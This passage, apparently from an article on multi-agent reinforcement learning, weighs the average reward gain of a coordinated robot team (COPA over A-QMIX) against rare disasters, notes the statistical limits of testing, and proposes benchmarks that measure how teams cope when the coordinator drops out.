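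Rare disasters can also reverse the result. With the original COPA figures and 99% availability, the team averages a reward of 174.4, 77.5 more than A-QMIX. Suppose that one episode in 10,000 ends in a disaster that a team without a coordinator would have avoided. The coordinator still raises the average reward only if the disaster reduces reward by less than 77.5 × 10,000 = 775,000, about the total from 4,400 normal episodes. The loss from a jammed aisle would probably be far below this limit, but the loss from a robot blocking an ambulance could exceed it.

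Testing can't easily rule out such a disaster. After 10,000 episodes without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the average loss from disasters would outweigh the coordinator's gains if the loss from each disaster exceeded about 258,000. A favorable average also matters little to an operator that a single disaster would put out of business.

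Lee and colleagues want future benchmarks to report how well teams cope when the coordinator drops out. The results will depend on when the coordinator is switched off. In the warehouse example, switching it off at random hours would give an average F of 95, suggesting that the team hardly needs it. Switching it off just after a change would give an F of 0.
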